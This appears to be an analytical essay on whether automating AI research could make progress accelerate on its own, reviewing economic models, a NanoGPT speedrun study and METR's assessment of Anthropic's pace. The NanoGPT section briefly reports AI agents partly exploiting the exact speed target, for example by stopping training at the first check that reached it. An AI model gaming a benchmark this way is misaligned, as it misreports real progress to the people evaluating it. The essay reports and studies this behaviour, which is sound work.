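Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question from the other direction by asking what would happen if researchers became much slower. They imagine three companies with the same total computing. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, none of them better than NormalCorp's median researcher, and only a week to do a year's research. AutomatedCorp has fifty times NormalCorp's staff, all of them world-class and working fifty times as fast.

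They guess that SlowCorp would make at most a tenth of NormalCorp's progress. They argue that if cutting labour slows progress that much, adding labour should speed it up by a similar factor, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is twenty times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be much slower but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why extra labour happens to stop helping at today's level.

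The production function with a ceiling is one explanation. The table uses this function with α = 0.5 and counts only the number of researchers and their working time.

| Company | Researchers | Working time | Progress if ρ = 0 | Progress if ρ = −0.2 | Progress if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | 1 week | 1/16 | 1/33 | 1/57 |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | 50 | 12 | 5 |

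A lower ceiling means a larger loss for SlowCorp and a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp. A sceptic can therefore agree that SlowCorp would be badly hampered and still expect only a fivefold speed-up from automation. Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this objection with the example of a wheat farmer, who would lose most of the crop with a hundredth of the water but gain little from a hundred times as much.

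They reply that nothing suggests AI companies are at such a balance point. Research computing grew more than ten-million-fold in the twelve years or so before they wrote, much faster than the number of researchers. If the two were poor substitutes, researchers should by now be the scarce input, and adding more researchers should help a lot. They also imagine aliens, who work fifty times more slowly than people, considering the same three companies. The aliens' AutomatedCorp would be much like our NormalCorp, so aliens who expected little gain from automation would badly underestimate what human researchers achieve.

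Greenblatt and Lifland concede that slowing researchers down differs in several ways from speeding them up. A week is very little time for people to start and finish a project, and losing the best researchers may hurt more than gaining extra ones helps. They partly allow for crowding by shrinking SlowCorp's staff only fivefold while expanding AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold. AutomatedCorp's chips are also no faster than anyone else's, so a training run of about five weeks would feel like five years to the company's researchers, although they could do other work in the meantime.

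Another problem is that the thought experiment places SlowCorp in today's world, where research methods suit companies with thousands of fast researchers. A company that had always had slow researchers would have developed methods that use more computing and less labour. SlowCorp would then do better than the thought experiment suggests, which would weaken the case for a large gain at AutomatedCorp. But AutomatedCorp could also adapt by developing methods that use more labour and less computing.

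The growth in computing is the best argument against a low ceiling, but the argument depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. If small experiments are informative enough, companies can run far more useful experiments than they could in 2012, and a shortage of good researchers is probably holding them back. If useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the number a company can run may not have risen since 2012, and a low ceiling remains possible.

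## Cheap tests and improvements that matter

A small AI experiment is useful only if it predicts what would happen in a large one. Drug companies similarly depend on cheap tests to predict how drugs will perform, because they can try only a few of their candidates in people. A test's predictive validity is how closely its ranking of the candidates matches the ranking that trials in people would give. *When Quality Beats Quantity* uses a simple model to show that small differences in predictive validity can matter more than huge differences in the number of candidates screened.

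### The arithmetic of a cheap test

Scannell and Bosley give every candidate two scores, one on the cheap test and one on the real outcome. Both scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them represents predictive validity. At a correlation of 1, the cheap test ranks the candidates perfectly, and at 0 it is useless. A candidate passes if its test score is above one cut-off, and it is good if its real score is above another. The company wants a high hit rate:

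hit rate = share of candidates that pass and are good ÷ share that pass

A stricter cut-off requires more screening. If only the top 1 in 10,000 pass, the company has to test about 10,000 candidates for each one it takes further. The table shows the model's results when 1 candidate in 100 is good.

| Correlation with the real outcome | Hit rate if the top 1 in 100 pass | If the top 1 in 10,000 pass | If the top 1 in 1,000,000 pass |
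|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 0.4 | 9% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 35% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 19% | 52% | 79% |

With a correlation of 0.4 and 10,000 candidates for each pass, the hit rate is 21%. Raising the correlation to 0.5 increases it to 35%. Without a better test, the company would have to screen a hundred times as many candidates to reach 35%. Extra screening achieves very little when the test is poor. A million candidates per pass at a correlation of 0.2 give the same hit rate as a hundred at 0.4.

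Output can fall even as tools improve. Suppose a company with a correlation of 0.5 buys machines that let it screen a million candidates per pass instead of 10,000. If it also moves to a disease where the correlation is only 0.4, its hit rate stays at 35% despite the new machines. If the correlation drops to 0.2, the hit rate falls to 9%. The company then needs almost twelve drugs in trials for each success instead of three, even though its laboratory is a hundred times more productive when measured by compounds screened per pass.

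A higher standard for success also lowers the hit rate. If cheap generics raise the standard so that only 1 candidate in 1,000 is good enough, the hit rate falls from 35% to 10% with the same test.

Several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In another of the paper's examples, a tenth of candidates are good and each test passes a tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome finds one good candidate for every 14 screened, whereas three successive tests with correlations of 0.6 find one for every 70. A second test can even lower the hit rate if it agrees closely with the first but predicts the outcome poorly. For example, if a cell test and a mouse test share a flaw, the same bad drugs pass both.

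The history of antidepressants fits this account. According to Drug Target Review, researchers discovered every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and watching what happened. They tested very few compounds, but their test was nearly perfect.

Scannell and Bosley present the decline in predictive validity as a hypothesis, which their model does not prove. Companies cannot measure predictive validity precisely, because that would mean giving large numbers of untested compounds to people. They use the model to show that a fall too small for most researchers to notice would cancel enormous improvements in tools.

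### Small training runs as tests

AI researchers usually judge a small training run by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, or by benchmarks, which are standard sets of automatically scored tasks. Their goal is to find methods that work well in the largest training runs and produce systems that are useful for varied work.

These tests have several advantages over tests in mice, which are a different species from the patient. A small language model is a smaller version of the actual product. Small runs can take minutes, so researchers can repeat them dozens of times to average out random variation. They can also train models at several sizes to see whether the ranking of methods holds. A company that finds a better small test can keep it secret and use it on every later idea, while a drug company's rivals can copy a promising target as soon as early trials reveal it.

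Results from small models can carry over to much larger ones. In October 2024, researchers working on the small language model NanoGPT developed Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which cut training time by 21%. Developers have since used it in much larger systems, including Kimi K2, which has about 8,000 times as many parameters. But one success isn't enough to estimate the correlation between small-scale and large-scale results, and failures are much less likely to become public.

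Small runs are less reliable when a method's advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did, because they can rank an excellent method too low. When a drug fails after promising animal tests, researchers at least learn that the tests were misleading, but researchers who abandon a good idea after a small run may never find out that it was good.

Usefulness on varied work is even harder to predict. Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI solutions that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. High scores on several benchmarks add little reassurance if the benchmarks share the same weakness.

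The table gives an idea of what automation could add if the number of large training runs were fixed. If AI researchers test a million ideas in small runs for each large run, instead of 10,000, and the correlation is 0.5, the share of large runs that succeed rises from 35% to 57%. A hundred times as many ideas therefore produce only about two-thirds more successes. Raising the correlation to 0.6 would have almost the same effect with no extra ideas. Real companies test far fewer ideas, but the comparison suggests that AI researchers should spend much of their time improving the tests.

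Automated researchers might also replace some tests with reasoning. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, points out that this depends on whether the performance of possible designs follows a pattern. If each design's performance were an independent random draw, even a very intelligent researcher could find good designs only by testing them. If there is a hidden pattern, an AI that learns it could skip many experiments. This applies to drugs too, but researchers can check predictions about algorithms more quickly.

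### The apple-picking model

Even with a reliable test, AI agents may run out of improvements they are able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. People are slower but can reach the whole tree. In a slightly simplified form, their equation is:

share of apples left = s × e^(−a − h) + (1 − s) × e^(−h)

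Here s is the share of apples low enough for agents to find, and a and h are the amounts of searching by agents and people. People can find both low and high apples. Suppose s is 30%, and a dollar buys ten times as much searching from agents as from people.

| Spending | Picked if all the money goes to the agent | Picked if it all goes to people |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $3,500 | 29% | 30% |
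| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The agent is twice as productive at first, but people catch up at about $3,500. Doubling the agent's budget to $7,000 would add less than 1% of the apples. A company that always spent its next dollar where it helped most would switch to people after spending about $1,350 on the agent.

Once people take over again, they make proportional progress at the same rate as before the agent arrived. Each new generation of AI therefore brings a one-time jump, whereas the usual models of automated research predict a lasting acceleration. The predictions differ because the Jones equation treats all progress as one quantity, while the apple-picking model tracks which improvements remain. If new AI models arrive often, the jumps could look like smooth growth.

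Each jump can also lead to another if the apples make the robot taller. Suppose an extra 10 centimetres of height brings enough new apples into reach for the robot to grow another 12. If that ratio holds, each step is larger than the last, and progress accelerates without human help. If those apples add only 8 centimetres, the steps shrink at the same rate and the robot's total growth levels off at 50 centimetres. The result depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agent's current reach, so progress could accelerate in one period and stall in the next.

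How far agents can advance AI research probably depends on the kind of research. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a finished model, where tests are cheap, but less well at pretraining, where testing whether a change works at scale is expensive.

A weakness of the apple-picking model is that it counts an apple as low simply because an agent can pick it. Scannell and Bosley make a similar complaint about low-hanging-fruit explanations of Eroom's law, since people often judge how high the remaining fruit hangs by the very productivity they want to explain. The model therefore needs an independent measurement of what agents can reach. Cunningham and Shetty's own estimates of that reach for March 2026 range from a week to about a month of professional work.

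### The NanoGPT spending study

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since tried to measure this in dollars. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress than the researchers on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate the human effort, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model assess how long each improvement had taken. Recent improvements took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1% of training time saved.

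Six AI models then worked alone for up to five days each, starting from the record of March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 on its own running costs and experiments. METR repeatedly reran their solutions to separate real gains from lucky runs.

The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no real progress because all their apparent gains were noise. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, reduced training time by about 1.5% and 1%. At METR's estimated rate, people would have reduced it by about 4% for $10,000.

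The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's were worth keeping. Some of the rest exploited the exact target, for instance by stopping training at the first check that happened to reach it. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though GPT-5.5 also found a good way to load data faster. Even this simple test could mislead, because random variation made useless changes look good and some real reductions in time came from tricks that would not help with other models.

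These results fit the apple-picking model, but the dollar figures are very uncertain. If people need $10,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400, and if they need only $1,000, it falls to $120. The baseline may well be too low, because METR did not count about 500 further hours that one contributor had spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that would add about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for six records.

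The agents also started from code that earlier agents had improved, so some of the easy improvements had already been made. METR chose a recent record because, in trials from an older one, some models remembered improvements that people had made later. METR also did not test people and agents working together, which could be more productive than either alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, and developers have released stronger models since. The horizons are therefore a poor guide to what AI can do now, but the method could show how quickly its capabilities are growing.

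In the human data, early gains cost only about $200 per 1%, mostly because contributors were borrowing known techniques. Research productivity fell sharply when the borrowed ideas ran out. After that, the estimated labour needed for each 1% gain stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which implies a β near zero. METR doubts that productivity would stay level over a wider range, and most of the labour estimates come from an AI model reading code, which is weak evidence. The contributors agreed that remaining ideas were getting harder to find, but said their own growing skill and better tools made up for it.

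### Ceilings and growth spurts

Some improvements have a fixed limit. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, perfect code can make it at most twice as fast. An AI that excels at this kind of optimisation could make rapid progress and then have almost nothing left to improve.

Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a growth spurt and show that it can happen even without a hard limit. Suppose training a system involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million, but making it a thousand times cheaper reduces it only to about $50 million. Efficiency can therefore at most double until AI can improve the other process too.

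During a spurt, progress may accelerate by itself, so r measured then would be a poor forecast of later progress. The total effect depends on how many parts of AI development the agents can improve and how much each can still improve. Low-level code may have little room left, but reaching GPT-2's performance has become 700 times more efficient since 2019, which shows that not every part has a low limit.

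### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could also keep getting better at AI research without improving as much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which make AI useful across the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. If algorithmic efficiency starts doubling twice as often, but each doubling adds half as much broad capability, then AI research has accelerated while AI's usefulness elsewhere improves no faster than before.

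They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because AI can practise most easily on tasks with quick and reliable checks. These include programming, many kinds of mathematics and algorithm design, so even a narrow acceleration could have large effects. But the loop could stall if AI gets better at tuning existing methods without getting better at finding deeper ones.

An AI system that was good only at AI research would do most other work poorly but, unlike a failed drug, it could still help build its successor.

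### The practice-data objection

Reed argues that AI companies lack the data to turn such a system into a general worker. He thinks that AI systems become good at what they practise, and that their developers build that practice piece by piece. He cites the company Mechanize, where an engineer may spend a week creating an environment to fix one weakness observed in a model.

Reed says that for most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but few records of people doing the work. Programming is an exception because the code itself is the work. A model trained on every book about negotiation is like a person who has read them all but never negotiated. He argues that more efficient learning would not help if the relevant data do not exist.

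Reed argues that simulated practice would not solve this either. AI researchers in a data centre could not tell whether a simulation rewarded the right behaviour in a job they did not understand. Some of the information also does not exist until people act. For example, nobody can be certain which product customers will prefer until they can buy it. He concludes that general superintelligence will require slow and expensive use of AI throughout the economy, much as drugs require clinical trials.

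Reed's argument about scarce data is a good reason to doubt that every skill would follow quickly from automated AI research. It is a much weaker reason to think the feedback loop will stop, since AI companies have plenty of data on programming and can run their own experiments. Reed also treats scarce data as if it were no data. AI companies already have customers in many occupations, and some of those customers may agree to share records of their work.

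Cunningham and colleagues suggest that narrow progress could lead to broader abilities. An AI system trying to raise benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning after its release. It could then start an unfamiliar job with little training and improve quickly while doing it, as people do. It would still need real-world practice, but perhaps for weeks instead of years.

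Reed replies that researchers could not recognise a better learning method without a realistic variety of problems to test it on. They can partly make up for this by training a system on some kinds of task and measuring how quickly it learns very different ones, such as new games or unfamiliar programming languages. These tests would miss much of what makes real jobs difficult, but they could still be useful, and companies could improve them by comparing the results with how quickly each new system learns at work.

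## Partial automation and the measured pace of AI progress

Models of self-improvement usually start from the point where AI can do all AI research. Today AI does part of the work and people do the rest, so an r above 1 may not be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Progress could still slow because people cannot keep up with their remaining tasks.

### Why capability and efficiency must both improve

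Tadepalli models AI research as a large set of different tasks, all of them necessary. People can do any of them, and AI can do some. "Capability" is the share of tasks that AI can do, and "efficiency" is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed. Capability has a narrower meaning here than usual. An AI that already writes code and learns to write better code with the same computing power has become more efficient, not more capable.

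Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and its efficiency rises without limit. The researchers leave those tasks to AI and move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people as before. If extra work on one task could not make up for a lack of work on another, total research effort would at most double. If it can partly make up for it, the ceiling is higher:

ceiling on research effort = human research effort ÷ (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(1/(1 − σ))

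Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table shows the ceiling as a multiple of what people achieve without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's main value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 75% | 4 | 35 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 134,000 |

Better efficiency brings a company closer to its ceiling but cannot raise it. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the lagging tasks determine the overall pace.

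Improving only AI's capability fails to keep progress from slowing for a different reason. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 1,000 more. Its research effort can never exceed that of 2,000 researchers, even if AI learns to do nearly every task, because each new task spreads the same AI labour more thinly. Only better efficiency adds AI workers, so without it the workforce stops growing and falling returns gradually slow progress.

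Each requirement can be written as a ratio of growth rates, like r. Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This ratio is r measured by the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the growth rate of the ceiling divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself, and in the long run the lower one determines how fast progress speeds up.

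### Tadepalli's estimates

Tadepalli measures efficiency progress with a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the fall in the cost of running freely available models, and the rest is split among two estimates for training and one for the small part of pretraining progress that does not depend on scale. The average is about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate (0.92) by that of the second (0.86) gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

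Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it publishes only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

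Turning the horizon into a share of tasks requires knowing how research time divides between short and long tasks. Tadepalli estimates this from tasks that METR timed people doing. On that estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Only about 46% of the horizon's growth came from better software, and the rest came from more computing, which the model holds fixed. The calculation is:

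capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

The 1.31 describes the spread of task lengths, 1.93 is the yearly growth of the horizon in logarithms, and 0.39 is 1 − σ.

Tadepalli then repeated both calculations 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| | Main estimate | Median of simulations | 95% range | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
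| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency alone prevented it in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is only the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, not the probability of such an acceleration. A result near one half was almost inevitable because the main estimate of efficiency returns was so close to the threshold.

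The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, all the other inputs together account for 24%, and combinations of inputs account for the rest. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The main estimate of efficiency returns is also sensitive to how it is calculated. It would be about 1.4 if running costs were the only evidence, and 0.8 if research effort included computing for experiments.

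The estimate of 3.45 for capability returns is less secure than its margin above the threshold suggests. The spread of long tasks is estimated from only 15 tasks of more than four hours, and none of the measured times exceeds 18.5 hours, whereas real research projects can last months. Fitting the same curve to every task longer than an hour lowers capability returns to about 1.4. If tasks also could not substitute for one another, returns would fall to about 0.5.

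The model's largest omission is computing for experiments, a shortage of which could stop an acceleration even if both returns were above 1. In the model, people still do some tasks at every level of technology, so it does not describe full automation. It represents AI systems that acquire better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency.

### How much each new model has to help

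Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar uncertainty by a different route. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

r × (gain in research effort per gain in capability) × (gain in capability per gain in algorithmic efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Across past models, each doubling of training computing added about 4.5 points. They assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds the same number, and set r at 1. In their notation, this makes the third quantity 6.5 (4.5 ÷ ln 2), so the second must be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by roughly 15%. At that rate, 4.5 points would double research effort, which would be enough to double efficiency again.

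Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, switching from the older model to the newer one would have to increase Anthropic's research effort by 15%.

To see whether recent models have helped that much, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. The difference is 16 points. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives:

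ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% a point

The product of the three quantities is then about 0.56 (1 × 0.087 × 6.5), well short of the threshold of 1. To reach it over those 16 points, AI would have had to increase research effort about twelvefold.

This result depends on r, which is also the largest source of Tadepalli's uncertainty. If algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the highest estimate, r is about 2.1 and each point needs to add only 7%, so the 9% figure would be above the threshold. If efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, each point would have to add about 42%.

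The gain per point may also have changed recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, each of those points would have added 17%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Why a fourfold gain is probably too high

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey at Anthropic and found that it provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, the wording and detail of its questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times (Cunningham and colleagues). Over 16 points, that would be only 2 to 4% per point, although not all of those workers were using the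 models available at Anthropic.

Quadrupling labour productivity also raises research effort less than fourfold, because research needs computing for experiments as well as labour. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, quadrupling labour raises the total by about 60% (4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6), or 3% per point.

Counting what engineers produce has similar problems. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls the increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

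Controlled experiments have become harder to run. METR (2026) tried to compare developers working with and without AI, but an increasing number refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. Their absence probably makes the measured benefit too small. Other developers ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not reliably tell how long each task took. In February 2026, METR called the results an unreliable guide to how much AI helps.

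Cunningham and colleagues suggest another method, which needs no survey. They estimate that one extra index point is worth about as much as 15 to 30% more computing for running AI researchers. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running them gives the gain in research effort per point. To reach the 15% threshold, that share would have to be at least half, and perhaps all, of research spending. AI companies do not publish the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. The lower self-reports in METR's survey, labour's limited share of research effort and the low spending on running AI researchers all suggest a gain below 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

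There is better evidence that AI has become useful for more than writing code. In an Anthropic comparison of AI research decisions, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the Mythos Preview model chose better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. This is evidence of improving judgement, but it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

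A more direct approach is to measure whether a company's models are improving faster. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

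METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

The main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested the difference could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

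METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so the 80% guess does not measure AI's effect over the whole period.

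Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it did this to protect secrets that competitors could use to speed up their own work. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and say that information was missing. It also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the matter.

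Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. In that version, the company considered the estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

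Anthropic's safety policy treats the factor of two as a warning threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in computing or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is slightly more cautious, calling it plausible that the models of July 2026 had crossed the threshold. It agrees with Anthropic that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

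These results came sooner than many forecasters expected. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR study in which experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing (computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, while skilled general forecasters gave 8%. METR reported only a doubling of pace at one company, but that change took little more than a year.

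### Other explanations for the faster pace

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It reports that AI is automating some parts of the work, but that people remain involved.

The two findings may be compatible. METR mainly measured how quickly finished models improved on well-specified tasks, whereas Google's statement is about the whole research process. In Tadepalli's model, AI could do many tasks very quickly without speeding up research much, because people would still have to do the rest. Google and Anthropic also use different models and may have adopted AI agents at different times. And some people might not consider a speed-up of 1.3, the low end of what METR considered plausible, to be significant.

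The companies may also have benefited from the same discovery at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that change to AI doing research, because coding agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores changed similarly about a year later. On this account, Anthropic's acceleration might come largely from reasoning training that reached its full effect later than at OpenAI.

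This explanation fits METR's lower figure for all developers. OpenAI's faster progress began during METR's comparison period, so including OpenAI raises the earlier pace and makes the recent change look smaller. The explanation also fits METR's view that factors other than AI had contributed in late 2025. But similar timing and size do not prove the same cause, and METR had internal evidence that outsiders could not see. AI assistance probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration, but the public data cannot confirm that it explains 80%.

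A new, larger model could also make a single jump look like a lasting change in pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, and dprkay's version still includes an acceleration, but there are too few models to separate the two effects well.

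### Diminishing returns and the choice of axes

The author Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that data on AI progress show diminishing returns. One objection is that his choice of axes determines the result, and the Epoch index shows how this can happen.

Each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, whether the increase is from 1 unit to 2 or from 1,000 units to 2,000. On a graph with ordinary axes, the curve rises steeply and then flattens, which looks like strongly diminishing returns. If each step along the compute axis represents a doubling, the same data form a straight line.

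The choice of vertical axis matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues define capability in their equations as the exponential of the index, so each additional point on the index multiplies capability by about 2.7. On that scale, each doubling of computing raises capability about 90-fold, and the same data show increasing returns.

The curve flattens because each extra point takes far more computing than the last. Whether a feedback loop would slow down depends on how much research each extra point makes possible, which a graph of scores against computing does not show. If each point raised research effort by 20%, the loop could accelerate despite the flattening curve, whereas at 5% it would slow down even if the curve were redrawn as a straight line. Similarly, METR's factor of two describes the slope of an index, and a doubling of that slope need not mean that AI's usefulness is growing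 twice as fast.

### Faster progress with growing inputs

Even if AI caused all of Anthropic's acceleration, r could still be below 1. Suppose a company doubles its research effort every year by adding staff and chips. If r is 0.8, its algorithmic efficiency doubles 0.8 times a year. AI then begins to help with research, and each doubling of efficiency adds 0.625 doublings of research effort.

The pace eventually settles at 1.6 doublings a year, twice as fast as before. Research effort now doubles twice a year, with one doubling coming from new staff and chips and the other from better AI (0.625 × 1.6 = 1). But progress would slow down if the company stopped hiring people and buying chips, because each doubling of efficiency would lead to only half of another doubling (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

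That product is the strength of the feedback loop, the same quantity that comes to about 0.56 with the inputs from Cunningham and colleagues. When inputs grow steadily and the strength stays constant below 1, the long-run effect on the pace is:

pace with feedback ÷ pace without feedback = 1 ÷ (1 − strength of the loop)

| Strength of the loop | Long-run pace while other inputs keep growing | Progress if other inputs stop growing |
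|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times as fast | Slows |
| 0.5 | 2 times as fast | Slows |
| 0.67 | 3 times as fast | Slows |
| 0.9 | 10 times as fast | Slows gradually |
| Above 1 | Keeps accelerating | Keeps accelerating |

A feedback loop with a strength of 0.56 would make progress about 2.3 times as fast. A company's progress could therefore double even if the loop cannot sustain itself.

METR's figure covers all improvement in Anthropic's models, including any that came from larger training runs. If software supplied half of past progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and the contribution from computing did not change, then doubling the overall pace means software improved three times as fast. That implies a strength of about 0.67. If AI caused only 80% of the software acceleration, the strength would be about 0.53.

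These values assume that the pace has already settled at its new level. If it is still rising, the loop could be stronger, and the first year of self-sustaining acceleration might look the same as the first year of a loop with a strength of 0.6. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If the loop's strength is below the threshold, the acceleration would not compound indefinitely, because each round of feedback would add less than the last.

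METR's finding about training compute does not settle this either. Faster growth in training compute may not explain the acceleration, but compute was still growing. OpenAI, at least, has also moved a much larger share of its compute to AI that works on research, which can speed up progress for a while at any value of r.

To test whether r exceeds 1, outsiders would need to know how fast total research effort is growing, including the computing power used to run AI researchers. AI companies do not publish this information.
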